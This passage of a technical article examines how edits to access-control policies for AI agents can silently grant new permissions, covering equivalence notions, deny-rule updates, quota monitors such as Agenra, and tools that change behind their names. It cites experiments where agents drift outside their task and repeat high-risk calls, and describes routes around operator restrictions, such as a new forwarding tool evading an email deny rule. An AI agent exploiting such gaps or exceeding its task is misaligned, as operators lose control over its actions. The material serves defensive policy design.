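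Assumptions in the guide can hide real differences between programs. One example from the 2023 paper compares two definitions of an orphan. If the records list Joseph's parents as alive but omit their own parents, one definition counts Joseph's parents as orphans and the other doesn't. The two definitions become equivalent if the guide assumes that everyone has exactly one recorded father and one recorded mother. A policy that relies on complete records has the same weakness, because a proof under that assumption doesn't cover an agent whose record is missing.

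External equivalence allows only facts to be added, so its guarantee would not cover the audit rule that left the merged policy for flagged agents without an answer set.

### New permissions need their own approval

Suppose the company adds a tool for wire transfers, and an edit adds this rule:

```
may_wire(A) :- may_deploy(A).
```

The rule concludes only a new predicate and contains no negation, so the edit is a conservative extension and leaves every old permission unchanged. But bot1 can now send money. The old policy allowed no wire transfers, so every transfer the new policy allows is a new grant. A containment test over tool calls would detect these grants, but a comparison restricted to the old vocabulary can't.

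New names for agents raise the same problem. In Lierler's definition for programs without variables, the vocabulary consists of complete statements such as `may_deploy(bot1)`. If someone registers bot3, reviews it and puts it on call, `may_deploy(bot3)` counts as new vocabulary, and the change is conservative even though another agent can now deploy. Harrison and Lierler avoid this by requiring both programs to use the same names. Fandinno, Pearce and colleagues describe a university admitting some students to a restricted web area, and they call this change a conservative extension. That is correct only if the old vocabulary contained no statements about those students, and their access is a new grant in either case.

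An operator should therefore list every permission in the new vocabulary and have someone approve each one separately. The list must be based on what the enforcement point treats as a permission. If it treats every predicate that begins with `may_` as one, a helper predicate with that prefix becomes a permission even if its author didn't intend it to. The list should also include new agents and the old permissions they receive.

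Each entry should give the conditions in terms of input facts. For the wire transfer rule, "agents that may deploy" is less informative than "any reviewed agent on call". The approver should also know that the two permissions are linked. If the operator later accepts edit A and lets contractors deploy, contractors will also be able to send wire transfers. To catch this, the operator has to add `may_wire` to the outputs as soon as someone approves the new permission, so the next comparison covers it.

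## Which guarantees survive later changes to rules and credentials?

An operator compares two versions of a policy once, but the edited version may stay in force for months while services issue and revoke credentials and people add, delete and rewrite rules. The result of the comparison still holds after such a change if the two versions agree when the same change is made to both. The last column of the table below is strong equivalence relative to the old predicates, which ignores private helpers such as `trusted`.

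| Later change | Today's facts | All input facts | Uniform equivalence | Strong equivalence | Old predicates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential issued | No | Yes, if it is an input fact | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it asserts a private predicate |
| Credential revoked | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule added | No | No | Only if both versions are Horn | Yes | Yes, unless it uses a private predicate |
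| Rule deleted | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rule rewritten | No | No | No | No | No |

If an edited policy and the baseline grant the same permissions under today's facts, that agreement is not guaranteed to survive any of these changes. Adding a contractor credential makes edit A's grants differ from the baseline's, and a revocation can do the same for other edits. Suppose an edit adds `may_deploy(A) :- reviewed(A), assigned(A).` Today the new rule covers only bot1, which the baseline already allows to deploy. When bot1's shift ends and the roster service revokes `oncall(bot1)`, the baseline no longer allows bot1 to deploy, but the edited policy still does.

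The other four comparisons cover every set of facts within their scope, so their guarantees survive issuing or revoking a credential, which only replaces one such set with another. This holds only if the operator leaves the credentials out of both versions when comparing them. If both versions contain the fact `audited(bot1).`, an edit can drop the condition `audited(bot1)` from a rule and still pass as strongly equivalent, but the versions are no longer equivalent once the fact is revoked.

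Added rules are harder to cover with a guarantee. Edit C agrees with the baseline on all input facts, but if the rule `trusted(A) :- contractor(A).` is added later, contractors can deploy under the edited version and not under the baseline. Uniform equivalence fails for the merged rules about flagged agents, because the audit team's rule left one version without an answer set. If both versions are Horn, uniform equivalence still holds after rules are added, because it is then the same as strong equivalence.

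A "yes" in the table is a relative guarantee that the new version allows no more than the old one would after the same change. A call that is refused now may still be allowed later. For example, if somebody adds the fact `may_deploy(bot2).` to both versions, both let bot2 deploy, and the guarantee still holds. An absolute guarantee, such as "bot2 can never deploy", holds only with limits on who may add what. If people may add any rule they like, one added fact is enough to grant the call, and even a deny rule can't prevent this if somebody may add `allowed(C)` directly.

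### Deleting a rule after edit D

The rule that edit D added has no effect while rule 1 is in place, and the two versions are strongly equivalent. Now an administrator decides to withdraw deployment from every agent and deletes rule 1. Under the baseline, no deployment rule is left. Under the edited policy, this one remains:

```
may_deploy(A) :- reviewed(A), oncall(A), mfa(A).
```

Agents with an `mfa` record can still deploy. Strong equivalence does not rule this out because it covers only additions. Rewriting rule 1 causes the same problem. If the administrator adds the condition `trained(A)`, the baseline requires everyone to be trained, but the edited policy lets untrained agents with an `mfa` record deploy.

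Deleting a rule is risky if it was in the versions when the operator compared them. If people added the rule to both versions after the comparison, deleting it is harmless because that only restores a case the comparison already covered.

A check for redundant rules would have helped. *Discovering Classes of Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs* (2011) studies when one rule can always be deleted if another is present. It answers the question for rules with at most three atoms, then proves that any exception to the pattern found there would already appear among rules that small. A loader with such a test could warn whoever wrote edit D to leave the new rule out.

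*Exception-Based Knowledge Updates* (2017) describes a stricter notion, strong update equivalence, which requires the same answer sets after both additions and removals of rules. Hardly any edit can pass. If we delete all of Old's rules from both versions, Old is empty and New keeps only the rules that the edit introduced. Those rules must then be strongly equivalent to no rules at all, like `p :- p.`

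The one-sided version, which only rules out new grants, is more useful. If an edit only deletes Horn rules, New's rules are a subset of Old's, and they stay a subset when people make the same additions, deletions and rewrites to both. Removing rules from a Horn program never lets it derive more, so the edit can't lead to a new grant as long as the later rules are Horn too.

The administrator could also withdraw permission to deploy without deleting anything. In a policy with deny-overrides, adding a deny rule for deployment blocks both the old route and the one through `mfa`. Strong equivalence covers this change because it is an addition.

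### Adding conditions to an existing rule

People often tighten a rule by adding a condition to it. Buraglio, Dvořák and Woltran (2026), in *On Strong Equivalence Notions in Logic Programming and Abstract Argumentation*, call this rule refinement and show that strong equivalence does not survive it. Their counterexample contains a fact that switches off the rules in which the two versions differ. A similar policy might contain a freeze on all reading:

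```
Old:  frozen.
      may_read(bot1) :- not suspended(bot1), not frozen.

New:  frozen.
      may_read(bot1) :- not frozen.
```

The versions are strongly equivalent because no addition can remove the fact `frozen.`, so neither version's reading rule applies, whatever is added. Suppose someone later replaces that fact with `frozen :- not released.` and adds `released.` The freeze then ends in both versions, but only New lets bot1 read while it is suspended. The original edit had dropped the suspension check, but no comparison based on additions could detect this while `frozen.` was a fact.

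Buraglio and colleagues also work out which programs stay equivalent under refinement. The two versions must have the same rule identifiers, and rules with the same identifier must have the same conditions. They must also have the same conclusion, except for rules that negate their own conclusion. In practice this means the versions must match almost rule for rule. Any two programs that pass are also strongly equivalent in the ordinary sense. The results cover only programs without positive conditions, so they don't apply directly to rules such as `may_deploy(A) :- reviewed(A), oncall(A).`

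An operator could hardly restrict edits to those that pass such a test. A more practical approach is to treat each deletion or rewrite as a new edit and compare the policy before and after it. For the deletion after edit D, that comparison would show no new grants, since the deletion only removes access. The administrator also needs to check whether the policy still allows any deployment, which is decidable for Datalog policies.

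### When removing access grants something else

With default negation, even an edit that only takes access away can lead to a new grant. Suppose an edit requires training before an agent may read files:

```
may_read(A) :- assigned(A), trained(A), not suspended(A).
```

bot1 has no training record, so it loses read access. The edit is a narrowing for every set of input facts. Later, another team wants to help agents that can't open the files for their assignments, and gives them a tool for requesting elevated rights:

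```
may_escalate(A) :- assigned(A), not may_read(A).
```

Under the added rule, bot1 may not escalate in the baseline policy because it may read. The edited policy removes bot1's permission to read, so the same rule now allows it to escalate, even though neither the edit nor the rule contains an obvious mistake.

The escalation rule is risky even without the edit. In either version of the policy, suspending bot1 removes its read access but gives it the right to escalate, even though a suspension is meant to take rights away.

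A loader can prevent this by rejecting any rule that puts `not` in front of a permission. The other team would then have to say directly who may escalate, for example agents with a `needs_help` record from a supervisor. The loader also has to check helper predicates, since a rule could define `can_open(A) :- may_read(A).` and then negate `can_open`.

### Credentials that come and go

Absolute guarantees become possible when some predicates can't change. *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2005) studies this for trust management, a form of access control in which many parties issue signed statements and delegate decisions to each other. Each party defines its own roles. A role is growth-restricted if nobody may add statements that define it, and shrink-restricted if nobody may remove them. All other roles can change freely. A closed predicate in a permission policy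 corresponds roughly to a growth-restricted role.

Their main example is a company in which managers have access to some resource and can pass it on to employees. In the notation used here, slightly simplified:

```
access(X)    :- manager(X).
access(X)    :- delegated(X), employee(X).
delegated(X) :- manager(M), gives_access(M,X).
employee(X)  :- manager(X).
employee(X)  :- programmer(X).

manager(alice).  programmer(bob).  programmer(carl).
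gives_access(alice,bob).
```

The five rules are fixed. The personnel department may appoint managers but not remove them, it may hire and dismiss programmers, and managers may give or withdraw access as they like. Alice and Bob have access now, and Carl doesn't. Li and colleagues ask four questions:

- Could Eve, an outsider, ever get access? Yes, if the department makes her a manager.
- Will Alice always have access? Yes, because nobody can remove her as a manager.
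- Will access always stay limited to Alice and Bob? No.
- Will everyone with access always be an employee? Yes.

Two extreme cases answer the first three questions. We find what always holds by removing every statement that people may remove and deriving what follows from the rest. We find what could ever hold by assuming that every role that may grow already contains everyone, including one fresh name that stands for all outsiders. Each calculation takes at most cubic time in the size of the policy. The method relies on Horn rules, because adding statements to a Horn program never removes a conclusion.

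The fourth question is a containment question and is harder. A new statement can put somebody into `access` or into `employee`, so the answer can change in either direction and neither extreme case is enough. The cost depends on which statements the language has:

| Statements in the language | Cost of checking containment |
|---|---|
| Members, and roles that include other roles | Polynomial time |
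| The same, plus intersections ("delegated and employee") | coNP-complete |
| The same, plus linked roles ("anyone a manager gives access to") | PSPACE-complete |
| All of these | Decidable, in coNEXP |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In the last case, if containment fails, there is always a counterexample of at most exponential size. All these questions are decidable, whereas the classical safety question for access matrices (whether somebody could ever obtain a given right) is undecidable in general.

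Li and colleagues argue that containment is also the most natural requirement. A company can require that "only employees have access" without naming anyone. To use the question about Eve, it would have to list everyone who should never have access, and to limit access to Alice and Bob, it would have to know whom it will hire.

Containment can also compare two versions of a policy. An operator can put both into one rule set under different names, such as `old_access` and `new_access`. The operator then fixes their rules, lets the credentials change as they do in practice, and checks whether `old_access` always contains `new_access`. Shmueli proved that no such test exists for Datalog in general, but one exists here because the trust-management language has only four simple forms of statement.

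Once the requirements hold, no change to an unrestricted role can break them, so operators need to repeat the analysis only for proposed changes to restricted roles. The restrictions can't depend on the current state, so an operator can't say that a role is fixed only while a certain agent is on call. The language also has no negation, so it can't represent a suspension.

### Policies in a changing environment

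Li and colleagues let unrestricted roles change in any order. In many systems the order matters, and Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi model it in *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies*. They write the policy in Datalog, with separate Permit and Deny rules, and describe its environment as a state machine. Each state is a set of facts, and events such as a deadline or a submitted review move the system from one state to the next. The policy blocks some events, so it affects which states the system can reach.

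They illustrate this with a conference where reviewers may read a paper's scores once they have submitted their own review. One version of the policy checks that the reviewer was assigned to the paper, and the other checks that the reviewer has no conflict of interest. If the chair discovers a conflict after a reviewer has submitted a review, only the version that checks assignments still lets the reviewer read the scores. The policies don't state whether conflicts can change after assignment, so comparing their text alone can't show whether the difference matters.

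For a finite model, checking whether the system can reach a state with a given undesirable property takes time polynomial in the numbers of states and names. To compare two policies, Dougherty and colleagues check the states the system can reach under the stricter one. In each state, the stricter policy must permit only requests that the other permits and deny every request that the other denies. Their procedure first tries a test like Sagiv's on each rule and explores the states only for rules that fail it. If the comparison fails, the procedure returns the request that violates one of these conditions and the sequence of events that leads to it.

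Exploring the states can show that an edit is harmless when a test on the rules alone would reject it. For example, if reviewers can only submit reviews for papers assigned to them, replacing the condition "assigned" with "has reviewed" narrows the policy.

Dougherty and colleagues also prove that the result still holds when someone adds the same rules to both policies, provided the environment lets requests through when no rule applies. Most agent policies refuse such requests. An added rule can then permit a request that used to be refused by default, which can lead to states that nobody checked. An operator can still use the theorem by running the comparison as if unmatched requests went through. This adds states that the real system can't reach, so the comparison may reject some safe edits, but it won't accept an unsafe one.

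### Properties that hold in every extension

Gheorghiu drops the model of the environment and asks what a policy's rules guarantee however people extend them. A policy Q extends P if it contains all of P's rules. The central definition says when P supports a property:

```
P supports a statement A   if P derives A
P supports φ ⇒ ψ           if every extension of P that supports φ
                           also supports ψ
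P supports 0               if P derives every statement
P supports ¬φ              if P supports φ ⇒ 0
```

The symbol 0 stands for a corrupt policy, which derives everything and so no longer distinguishes allowed calls from forbidden ones. Negation is much stronger than default negation, because a policy P supports ¬φ only if adding φ would corrupt P. Two further clauses define "and" and "or" through the statements that follow from them.

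A property supported in P stays supported in every extension of P, because any further extension also extends P. Gheorghiu's proposition states the inclusion backwards, but the proof is for the intended direction. The result depends on the language having no default negation and on nobody retracting a rule, so it covers only changes that issue credentials or add rules.

Gheorghiu proves that checking a policy's infinitely many extensions reduces to searching for one proof. To check φ ⇒ ψ, we add φ to the policy and try to prove ψ. To check that a policy would be corrupt, we try to prove a statement that appears nowhere else. Sagiv's test works this way for simple properties. For example, the old policy supports `reviewed(k) ⇒ oncall(k) ⇒ may_deploy(k)` exactly when `may_deploy(k)` follows after we add `reviewed(k)` and `oncall(k)`.

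Gheorghiu's delegation example does not hold up. A committee member may delegate a paper to a sub-reviewer only if the sub-reviewer has no conflict of interest. We could write the rule like this:

```
delegate(M,R,P) :- pc_member(M), cleared(R,P).
```

Gheorghiu states that the policy supports `delegate(m,r,p) ⇒ ¬conflicted(r,p)`, arguing that any extension that derives a delegation must also derive the absence of a conflict. This doesn't follow, because an extension can contain `delegate(m,r,p)` as a bare fact, without using the rule, and can also contain `conflicted(r,p)`. The property would then require the extension to derive every statement, and nothing in the policy makes it do so.

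The last rule in Gheorghiu's sample program for the conference derives `violation(m,p)` when a conflicted member may review a paper. This is only a label and corrupts nothing, so the program doesn't support the ban on reviewing one's own paper either.

Adding a rule that derives every statement when `delegate(M,R,P)` and `conflicted(R,P)` both hold repairs the delegation example, so the property holds in all extensions. But a conflicting delegation would then make the policy allow every call, so the enforcement point must first test for corruption and refuse every call if it finds any. Closing `delegate` to outsiders is simpler, but the guarantee would no longer cover all extensions.

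Gheorghiu also describes the proof search as a decidable procedure, which is too strong a claim for the language as a whole. The language's formulas consist of atoms, implications and "for all X", where X stands for an atom. In *What's Decidable about (Atomic) Polymorphism?*, Pistone and Tranchini (2021) study a type system whose types are exactly these formulas. A type has a program if and only if that formula has a proof, and they show that no algorithm can decide this for every type, even with X restricted to atoms.

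The claim does hold for a useful part of the language. Pistone and Tranchini also report that ordinary propositional formulas translate faithfully into this system. Gheorghiu uses the same translation of "and" and "or", and provability in intuitionistic propositional logic is decidable. An algorithm can therefore always decide whether a policy supports a property if the policy has finitely many names and its author uses "for all X" only to express these connectives and corruption. The repaired delegation policy meets these conditions.

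### Updates to deny rules

Operators rely on deny rules to block calls that must never go through, whatever else changes. In *When Answering Is Administering*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) study policies that other parties are also allowed to update. They find that several existing agent systems fail to keep the operator's restrictions in force, and they show formally which updates a system can safely accept.

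Write M(R) for the set of actions that the rules R deny outright. Calls that lead to a prompt don't count, since somebody may approve them. If the system doesn't record who wrote each rule, it may accept an update from R to R′ only if

```
M(R′) ⊇ M(R)
```

so that every call denied before the update stays denied after it. The condition composes over any number of updates. If each update keeps the denied set of the policy before it, then M(Rₜ) ⊇ ... ⊇ M(R₁) ⊇ M(R₀), and every call that the operator denied at the start is still denied.

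Fei and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition is safe. The system has access only to the current rules, and the operator might have written all of them. If it accepts an update that drops a denial, it could be dropping one the operator wrote.

The condition must hold for every component that reads the rules. When deny rules always take precedence, the permission check still denies every call it denied before an allow rule was added. But a sandbox may use the same allow rules as its list of reachable hosts, in which case adding one loosens the sandbox.

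A drawback of this condition is that a party can't withdraw a deny rule that it added itself. Recording the author of each rule solves this. The system then accepts an update from one party only if the denied set of every other author's rules doesn't shrink. It isn't enough to check at each step whether some other author's rule still denies the call:

1. The operator's policy contains a deny rule.
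2. Another party adds an identical rule.
3. That party deletes the operator's rule. The copy still denies the same calls, so nothing seems to change.
4. The party deletes its own copy, which only it had written.

Each step looks harmless, but together they remove the operator's restriction. A separate check for each author rejects step 3. The simplest safe version lets each party delete only rules with its own label, so it doesn't need to compare patterns. These results assume that any author's denial always holds in the combined policy, as it does under deny-overrides.

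Without labels, the system has to decide whether the remaining deny rules still cover a deleted one. This is easy if the patterns use only one kind of wildcard. Suppose `*` stands for any text and somebody deletes the deny rule for `git push *`. We replace the `*` with a character that no rule contains, such as `§`, and test the string `git push §`. Only a wildcard can match `§`, so a remaining rule that matches this string, such as `git *`, also matches everything the deleted rule covered. If no remaining rule matches it, the deletion allows at least this string.

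With two kinds of wildcard, several rules may together cover the deleted one even though none does so alone. If `?` stands for exactly one character, the patterns `log` and `log?*` together cover everything that `log*` covers, but `log` alone misses `logs` and `log?*` alone misses `log`. Fei and colleagues show that deciding whether the remaining rules cover the deleted one is then coNP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of deciding whether a list of alternative conditions covers every possible case. A system can avoid solving this problem by accepting a deletion only when a single remaining rule clearly covers the deleted one. It will then reject some harmless deletions, but it will never accept one that loses a denial.

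### Which baseline to compare against

So far the baseline has been the version just before the edit. This keeps each review small, because the approver sees only what is new. But every approved expansion becomes part of the next baseline, as it does in Progent. If a transfer limit starts at 100 and each edit raises it by 10%, twenty approved edits bring it to about 673, an increase that perhaps nobody would have approved in one step.

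A fixed ceiling, such as the reference policy that AWS suggests, prevents this drift because every version must stay within it. If the ceiling for transfers is 200, the eighth increase fails.

The relative guarantees in the table assume that people make each later change to both versions. Nobody routinely adds new rules to a ceiling, so the operator has to recheck the policy against it after each rule change. New credentials don't require another check if the comparison covered all facts, because both policies use the same facts. But if the ceiling allows contractors to deploy, each new contractor credential expands what it permits. To prevent this, the operator should write the ceiling using predicates that outsiders can't extend, or use a containment requirement such as "only employees have access".

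Monitoring such a requirement can be difficult when other organisations issue the credentials. In *Integrity Constraints in Trust Management*, Etalle and Winsborough examine which parts of the policy state must be monitored to detect a violation, and consider the problem that some participants can't be trusted to help. If a partner company defines who counts as its employee, for example, the operator may learn of a change only when a new credential arrives with a request.

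Using both baselines is usually worth the extra query, because a new grant below the ceiling shows up only in the comparison with the previous version. The ceiling will sometimes need to change, for example when the company adds a tool. Raising it weakens the check on all later edits, so an increase should require approval from someone who didn't write the edit that needs it.

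## What does a call-by-call check miss when permissions can be used up?

Every comparison so far treats a call as either allowed or refused, given the facts that hold. This does not work when a permission can run out. If an agent may send one email per task, the policy allows the first email and refuses the second, even if the second is the same call, with the same recipient and text. The containment test for single calls cannot classify such a call as simply allowed or refused.

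We therefore have to compare sequences of calls. Write Seq(P) for the sequences that policy P lets through from the start of a task. An edit adds no sequence if

```
Seq(new) ⊆ Seq(old)
```

### Checks without memory

Quotas can make a verdict depend on earlier calls, and so can rules about order. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent that is diagnosing a failed deployment. It may select an unreviewed build, record a review, and route production traffic to the selected build, but it must not route traffic to a build that nobody has reviewed. So "select, review, route" is allowed and "select, route" is forbidden, although the routing call is identical in both.

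Their lemma is that for some policies over sequences, no fixed list of permitted actions, checked without memory, can be both safe and fully permissive. The proof uses a policy that allows *a* alone and *b* alone but forbids *a* followed by *b*. A check that uses only the current action and the list gets the same input whether *b* comes first or after *a*. It must therefore either allow *b* in both cases, which lets the forbidden sequence through, or refuse it in both, which blocks *b* even when it is the only call.

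Zhu and Wang acknowledge that the idea is old, but it applies directly to agents that change their own plans. They built 48 pairs of workflows, each with a legitimate version and one that drifts outside the task. A memoryless list let 33 of the 48 drifting workflows reach a forbidden state, while a check that used both past and planned calls let none reach one. Zhu and Wang designed the cases to test such constraints, so 33 out of 48 is not an estimate of how often real agents would get past a list.

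### A wider permission that loses a workflow

When a policy has quotas, an edit can also change which permission a call uses up. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for such policies. An Agenra permission names an action, the resources it covers, the arguments it accepts, and a quota. For each call, the monitor goes through the permissions in order and uses the first one that matches and has quota left. If there is none, it refuses the call. The monitor deducts from the permission's quota before the tool runs and does not restore the quota if the tool fails.

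In their main example, an editor widens the first of two permissions:

```
Old:  1. delete B       (once)
      2. delete A       (once)

New:  1. delete A or B  (once)
      2. delete A       (once)
```

The new text looks strictly more generous. Here is what happens to each sequence of two calls:

| Sequence | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Allowed: A uses permission 2, B uses permission 1 | B refused: A has used permission 1, and permission 2 doesn't cover B |
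| A, then A | Second A refused: permission 2 is empty | Allowed: the first A uses permission 1, the second uses permission 2 |
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| B, then B | Second B refused | Second B refused |

The edit removes the sequence AB and adds AA. Deleting A a second time matters if, for example, somebody has restored the file in between. Both policies allow five sequences, counting the empty one and the two single calls, so comparing totals would not reveal the change.

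A test of single calls can't detect this. At the start of a task, both versions allow A and both allow B, so containment holds in both directions and the edit appears to change nothing. A trial run that deletes B and then A also succeeds under both versions. Treating the remaining quotas as input facts wouldn't help, because the same calls can leave the two versions with different quotas. After one deletion of A, the old policy has permission 1 left and the new policy has permission 2.

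### Adding nothing forbidden, losing nothing legitimate

An edit to such a policy has to meet two obligations. It should not allow a forbidden sequence, and it should not lose a legitimate one. Shivakumar and colleagues call the first safety and the second preservation. Preservation is also a containment, in the opposite direction from a narrowing:

```
Seq(old) ⊆ Seq(new)
```

For the deletion example, they listed six workflows that must keep working: A, B, AB and BA as single batch calls, plus AB and BA as separate calls. They also listed what must never happen, namely AA, BB, or any deletion of a third file, C. Four edits to the old policy show how the obligations come apart:

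| Edit | Workflows kept | Forbidden sequence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Widen permission 1 to cover A or B | 4 of 6 | AA |
| Append a second permission for A | 6 of 6 | AA |
| Remove the permission for A | 1 of 6 | None |
| Swap the two permissions | 6 of 6 | None |

An operator has to check both that an edit is safe and that it keeps every workflow, because neither implies the other. Appending a permission for A is unsafe even though it keeps every workflow, and removing the permission for A is safe but loses almost all of them.

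A tool that checks preservation can also detect new grants if the operator swaps the two versions. If going from the new policy back to the old one preserves every sequence, the edit has added none, provided the check covers every call that either version allows. For example, lowering a quota adds no sequences because raising it back preserves them all. The swapped check rejects every added sequence, including those that somebody wanted. Shivakumar and colleagues instead search for sequences on the forbidden list, up to a chosen length.

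### Comparing what is left after each call

Listing all sequences is impractical for larger quotas, so Agenra's preservation check compares the usage counters. It looks for a relation between the old and new counters, called a simulation, that holds at the start and still holds after every call the old policy allows. If the new policy has quota left for every call the old policy does whenever the relation holds, then by induction the new policy allows every sequence the old one did, however long.

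For an edit that raises quotas, the relation is "every permission has at least as much quota left in the new policy as in the old". Suppose the old policy counts a call against permission *j*. Since *j* has at least as much quota left in the new policy, the new policy counts the call against either *j* or an earlier permission *k*.

- If it charges *j*, both versions lose one unit of the same permission and the relation still holds.
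- If it charges *k*, the old policy must have skipped *k* because *k* was empty. The new policy can't have less than nothing left there, and at *j* only the old policy has lost a unit. The relation holds again.

The widened permission breaks the second step. When the agent deletes A, the new policy uses a unit of permission 1. The old policy still has that unit, because its version of permission 1 doesn't cover A. The new policy then has less of permission 1 than the old one, and the next call, a deletion of B, needs the missing unit.

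Agenra certifies three kinds of edit by their form alone:

- raising a quota
- appending permissions at the end of the list
- swapping two neighbouring permissions that no call could both match

Suppose three permissions cover {A, B}, {A, C} and {D}, in that order, and each can be used once. An edit moves the permission for {D} to the front and raises the quota of {A, B} to two. Agenra accepts the combined edit as two swaps and a quota increase, because {D} overlaps with neither of the other permissions. It does not certify a swap of {A, B} and {A, C}, because both cover A and their order decides which one a deletion of A uses up.

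For other edits with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a list of pairs of old and new counters. The checker confirms that the starting pair is on the list. For each pair on the list and each charge the old policy can make, it also confirms that the new policy can make the same charge and that the resulting pair is on the list. No such list exists for the widened permission, because deleting A leads to a pair in which only the old policy can charge B.

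The checker runs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that verifies proofs by computer. Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean that both kinds of certificate guarantee preservation. The checker itself computes which permissions match which calls, using the same matching code as the running monitor, so a mistake in Python's proposal can't produce a false certificate. The proofs cover the whole monitor as well as the counters, including addresses that the agent discovers during the task, failed calls, and approvals by a person. If the checker rejects a proposal, the edit may still be harmless.

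### Choosing which permission to charge

Replacing the rule that charges the first match would fix this example, but not the problem in general. If the new policy had charged the first deletion of A to permission 2, permission 1 would have been free for B. But *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic* (Barth and Mitchell, 2006) showed that the problem remains under any such rule for the licences that digital music players enforce. Any algorithm that decides which right to use as each action occurs will sometimes refuse actions under a more flexible licence that it allows under a stricter one.

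Shivakumar and colleagues give a version with two permissions, {A, B} and {A, C}, each good for one call. The agent first requests A, and the monitor must choose which permission to use up before the next request arrives. It can't allow a later B if it uses up {A, B}, or a later C if it uses up {A, C}. Either way, a stricter policy would have allowed the blocked call. With {B} and {A, C}, for example, A could only use the second permission, so B would still be allowed.

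Barth and Mitchell propose two remedies. The first restricts licences to a class for which some online algorithm never has this problem, and they identify the largest such class. The second lets the player revise earlier choices, so when B arrives, the player moves the charge for A to the other permission. Their algorithm for this uses linear logic, in which a proof uses up its premises.

Agenra adopts neither remedy. Banning overlaps would rule out pools that several users share on purpose. Reassigning charges would preserve AB in the deletion example, but it would still allow AA unless the policy also limited each file separately. Its fixed order makes it easy to predict which permission a call will use, but requires checking edits for lost workflows.

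Widening a permission can rule out a sequence that was allowed before, as one of Barth and Mitchell's examples shows. A licence allows one play of song a, b or c, and one play of song d by a certain date. An edit widens the dated right to cover a as well. The industry's rule is to use dated rights first, so playing a now uses up the right needed to play d. Shivakumar and colleagues counted 11 allowed sequences of at most two plays under the old licence and 15 under the new one. Although the total is higher, the new licence no longer allows "a, then d", and Agenra does not certify the edit.

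### 51 edits and a second email

Shivakumar and colleagues tested the certificates on 51 edits. These include all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions, as well as added and removed permissions and changes to quotas, resources and arguments. To find which edits block a workflow the old policy allowed, a separate program explored every sequence of calls, using its own code to match calls to permissions and deduct their uses.

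| | Edits | Certified by form | Certified by counter pairs | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve every workflow | 21 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Lose a workflow | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The checker certified none of the 30 harmful edits, as the proofs predict. It also certified all 21 harmless edits, which is more informative because nothing guarantees that it will. But the researchers wrote the edits themselves, so we can't infer from this result what share of real maintenance the method would cover. Two of the certified edits also violate the separate safety requirements.

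They did find one real edit to certify. Dyad, an open-source agent application, raised its free quota from 5 messages to 10, according to *Basic Agent free quota increased to 10 messages*. *More free Basic Agent messages, build verification in Agent mode* announced a later increase, to 20 a day. Agenra certifies the first increase by its form. However, Dyad refunds failed messages and renews the quota over time, and Agenra's model includes neither refunds nor renewals. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages sent one after another within a single quota period.

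Raising a quota is riskier when each call has an effect that can't be undone. In another test application, an agent reads a confidential report, writes a shareable version, looks up Alice's address and emails her that version. Each permission allows one call, and a reviewer approves each exact message. Raising the lookup quota to two lets the agent confirm the address before sending. Raising the send quota to two also preserves every workflow, and Agenra certifies the change, but the agent can now send the shareable version twice if the reviewer approves both messages.

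Agenra's search tool found the second send. With a send quota of one, it found no violation in any sequence of up to eight events. Checking sequences of up to six events took less than a second, but checking up to eight took about two and a half minutes, so the search is practical only for short workflows.

An operator might well make this edit to let the agent retry after a failure. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of models on high-risk actions when the agent couldn't tell whether a call had worked. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58.0% when the call had worked but the confirmation was lost, which is when a repeat does the most harm. In a related test, Progent, whose rules don't count earlier calls, allowed every duplicate call.

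Xu and colleagues suggest a safer way to allow retries. Each retry carries the same identifying key as the first attempt, so the receiving service can return the earlier result without acting again. The quota stays at one, but this works only if the service recognises such keys.

### What the certificate assumes

Agenra's proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, from the check to the result. Suppose two workers share a quota of one and ask to send at the same moment. If the monitor checks both requests before it charges either, both checks show one send left and both requests go through. Agenra uses a lock to prevent this. Xu and colleagues combine the check and the charge into a single step, so that only one of the competing requests can succeed. In their tests with eight simultaneous requests per action, no action exceeded its limit. Agenra's preservation proof doesn't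 cover an application that keeps several calls open at once, even if its counters are correct.

The proofs also assume that services return the same results under both policies. Preservation means only that the new policy still allows the old sequence of calls and results, and the agent may make different calls. With the larger lookup quota, for example, the agent might look up Alice's address twice and get two different answers. Agenra then treats the address as invalid for the rest of the task and refuses the email, which it would have allowed after a single lookup.

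Finally, an operator has to trust the Python layer that translates policies for Lean and passes approved calls to the tools. That layer must run exactly the call that Lean checked, and the tool declarations must be accurate. In one test, Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch deletion tool with fewer effects than it had. The monitor counted the declared deletions against the permissions, but the tool made another deletion that no permission covered.

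## What can change while the policy text stays the same?

A proof about two policy versions compares formulas containing names such as `send_email` and `may_deploy`. The result applies to a running agent only if each name still refers to the same tool, recipient or agent as when the proof was made, and if every effect passes through the enforcement point (complete mediation). Either assumption can become false without a policy edit to review.

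### Tools that change behind their names

Suppose a policy lets an agent call `summarize(file)` on internal documents, and the tool runs on the company's own machines. An update then makes the tool send each file to an outside service. The policy still allows the same calls, but each one now discloses a document to another company. In their review *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that somebody must reassess whether the existing permission covers the tool's new behaviour after such a change, even though the tool's name and arguments are the same.

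A newly registered tool can get around an old deny rule. Suppose an operator permits every tool on the office server, but requires approval for email:

```
allowed(C) :- permit(C), not deny(C).
permit(C)  :- call(C,T), server(T,office).
deny(C)    :- call(C,send_email), not approved(C).
```

The office server now adds a tool called `forward_thread`, which can send a conversation to any address. The permit rule covers it and the deny rule doesn't, so the agent can send email without approval. Comparing this policy with an earlier version that has the same rules wouldn't reveal the problem, because both versions allow the new tool. A policy that permits tools individually by name would block `forward_thread` by default.

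The operator can instead write the deny rule in terms of effects:

```
permit(C)  :- call(C,T), server(T,office), vetted(T).
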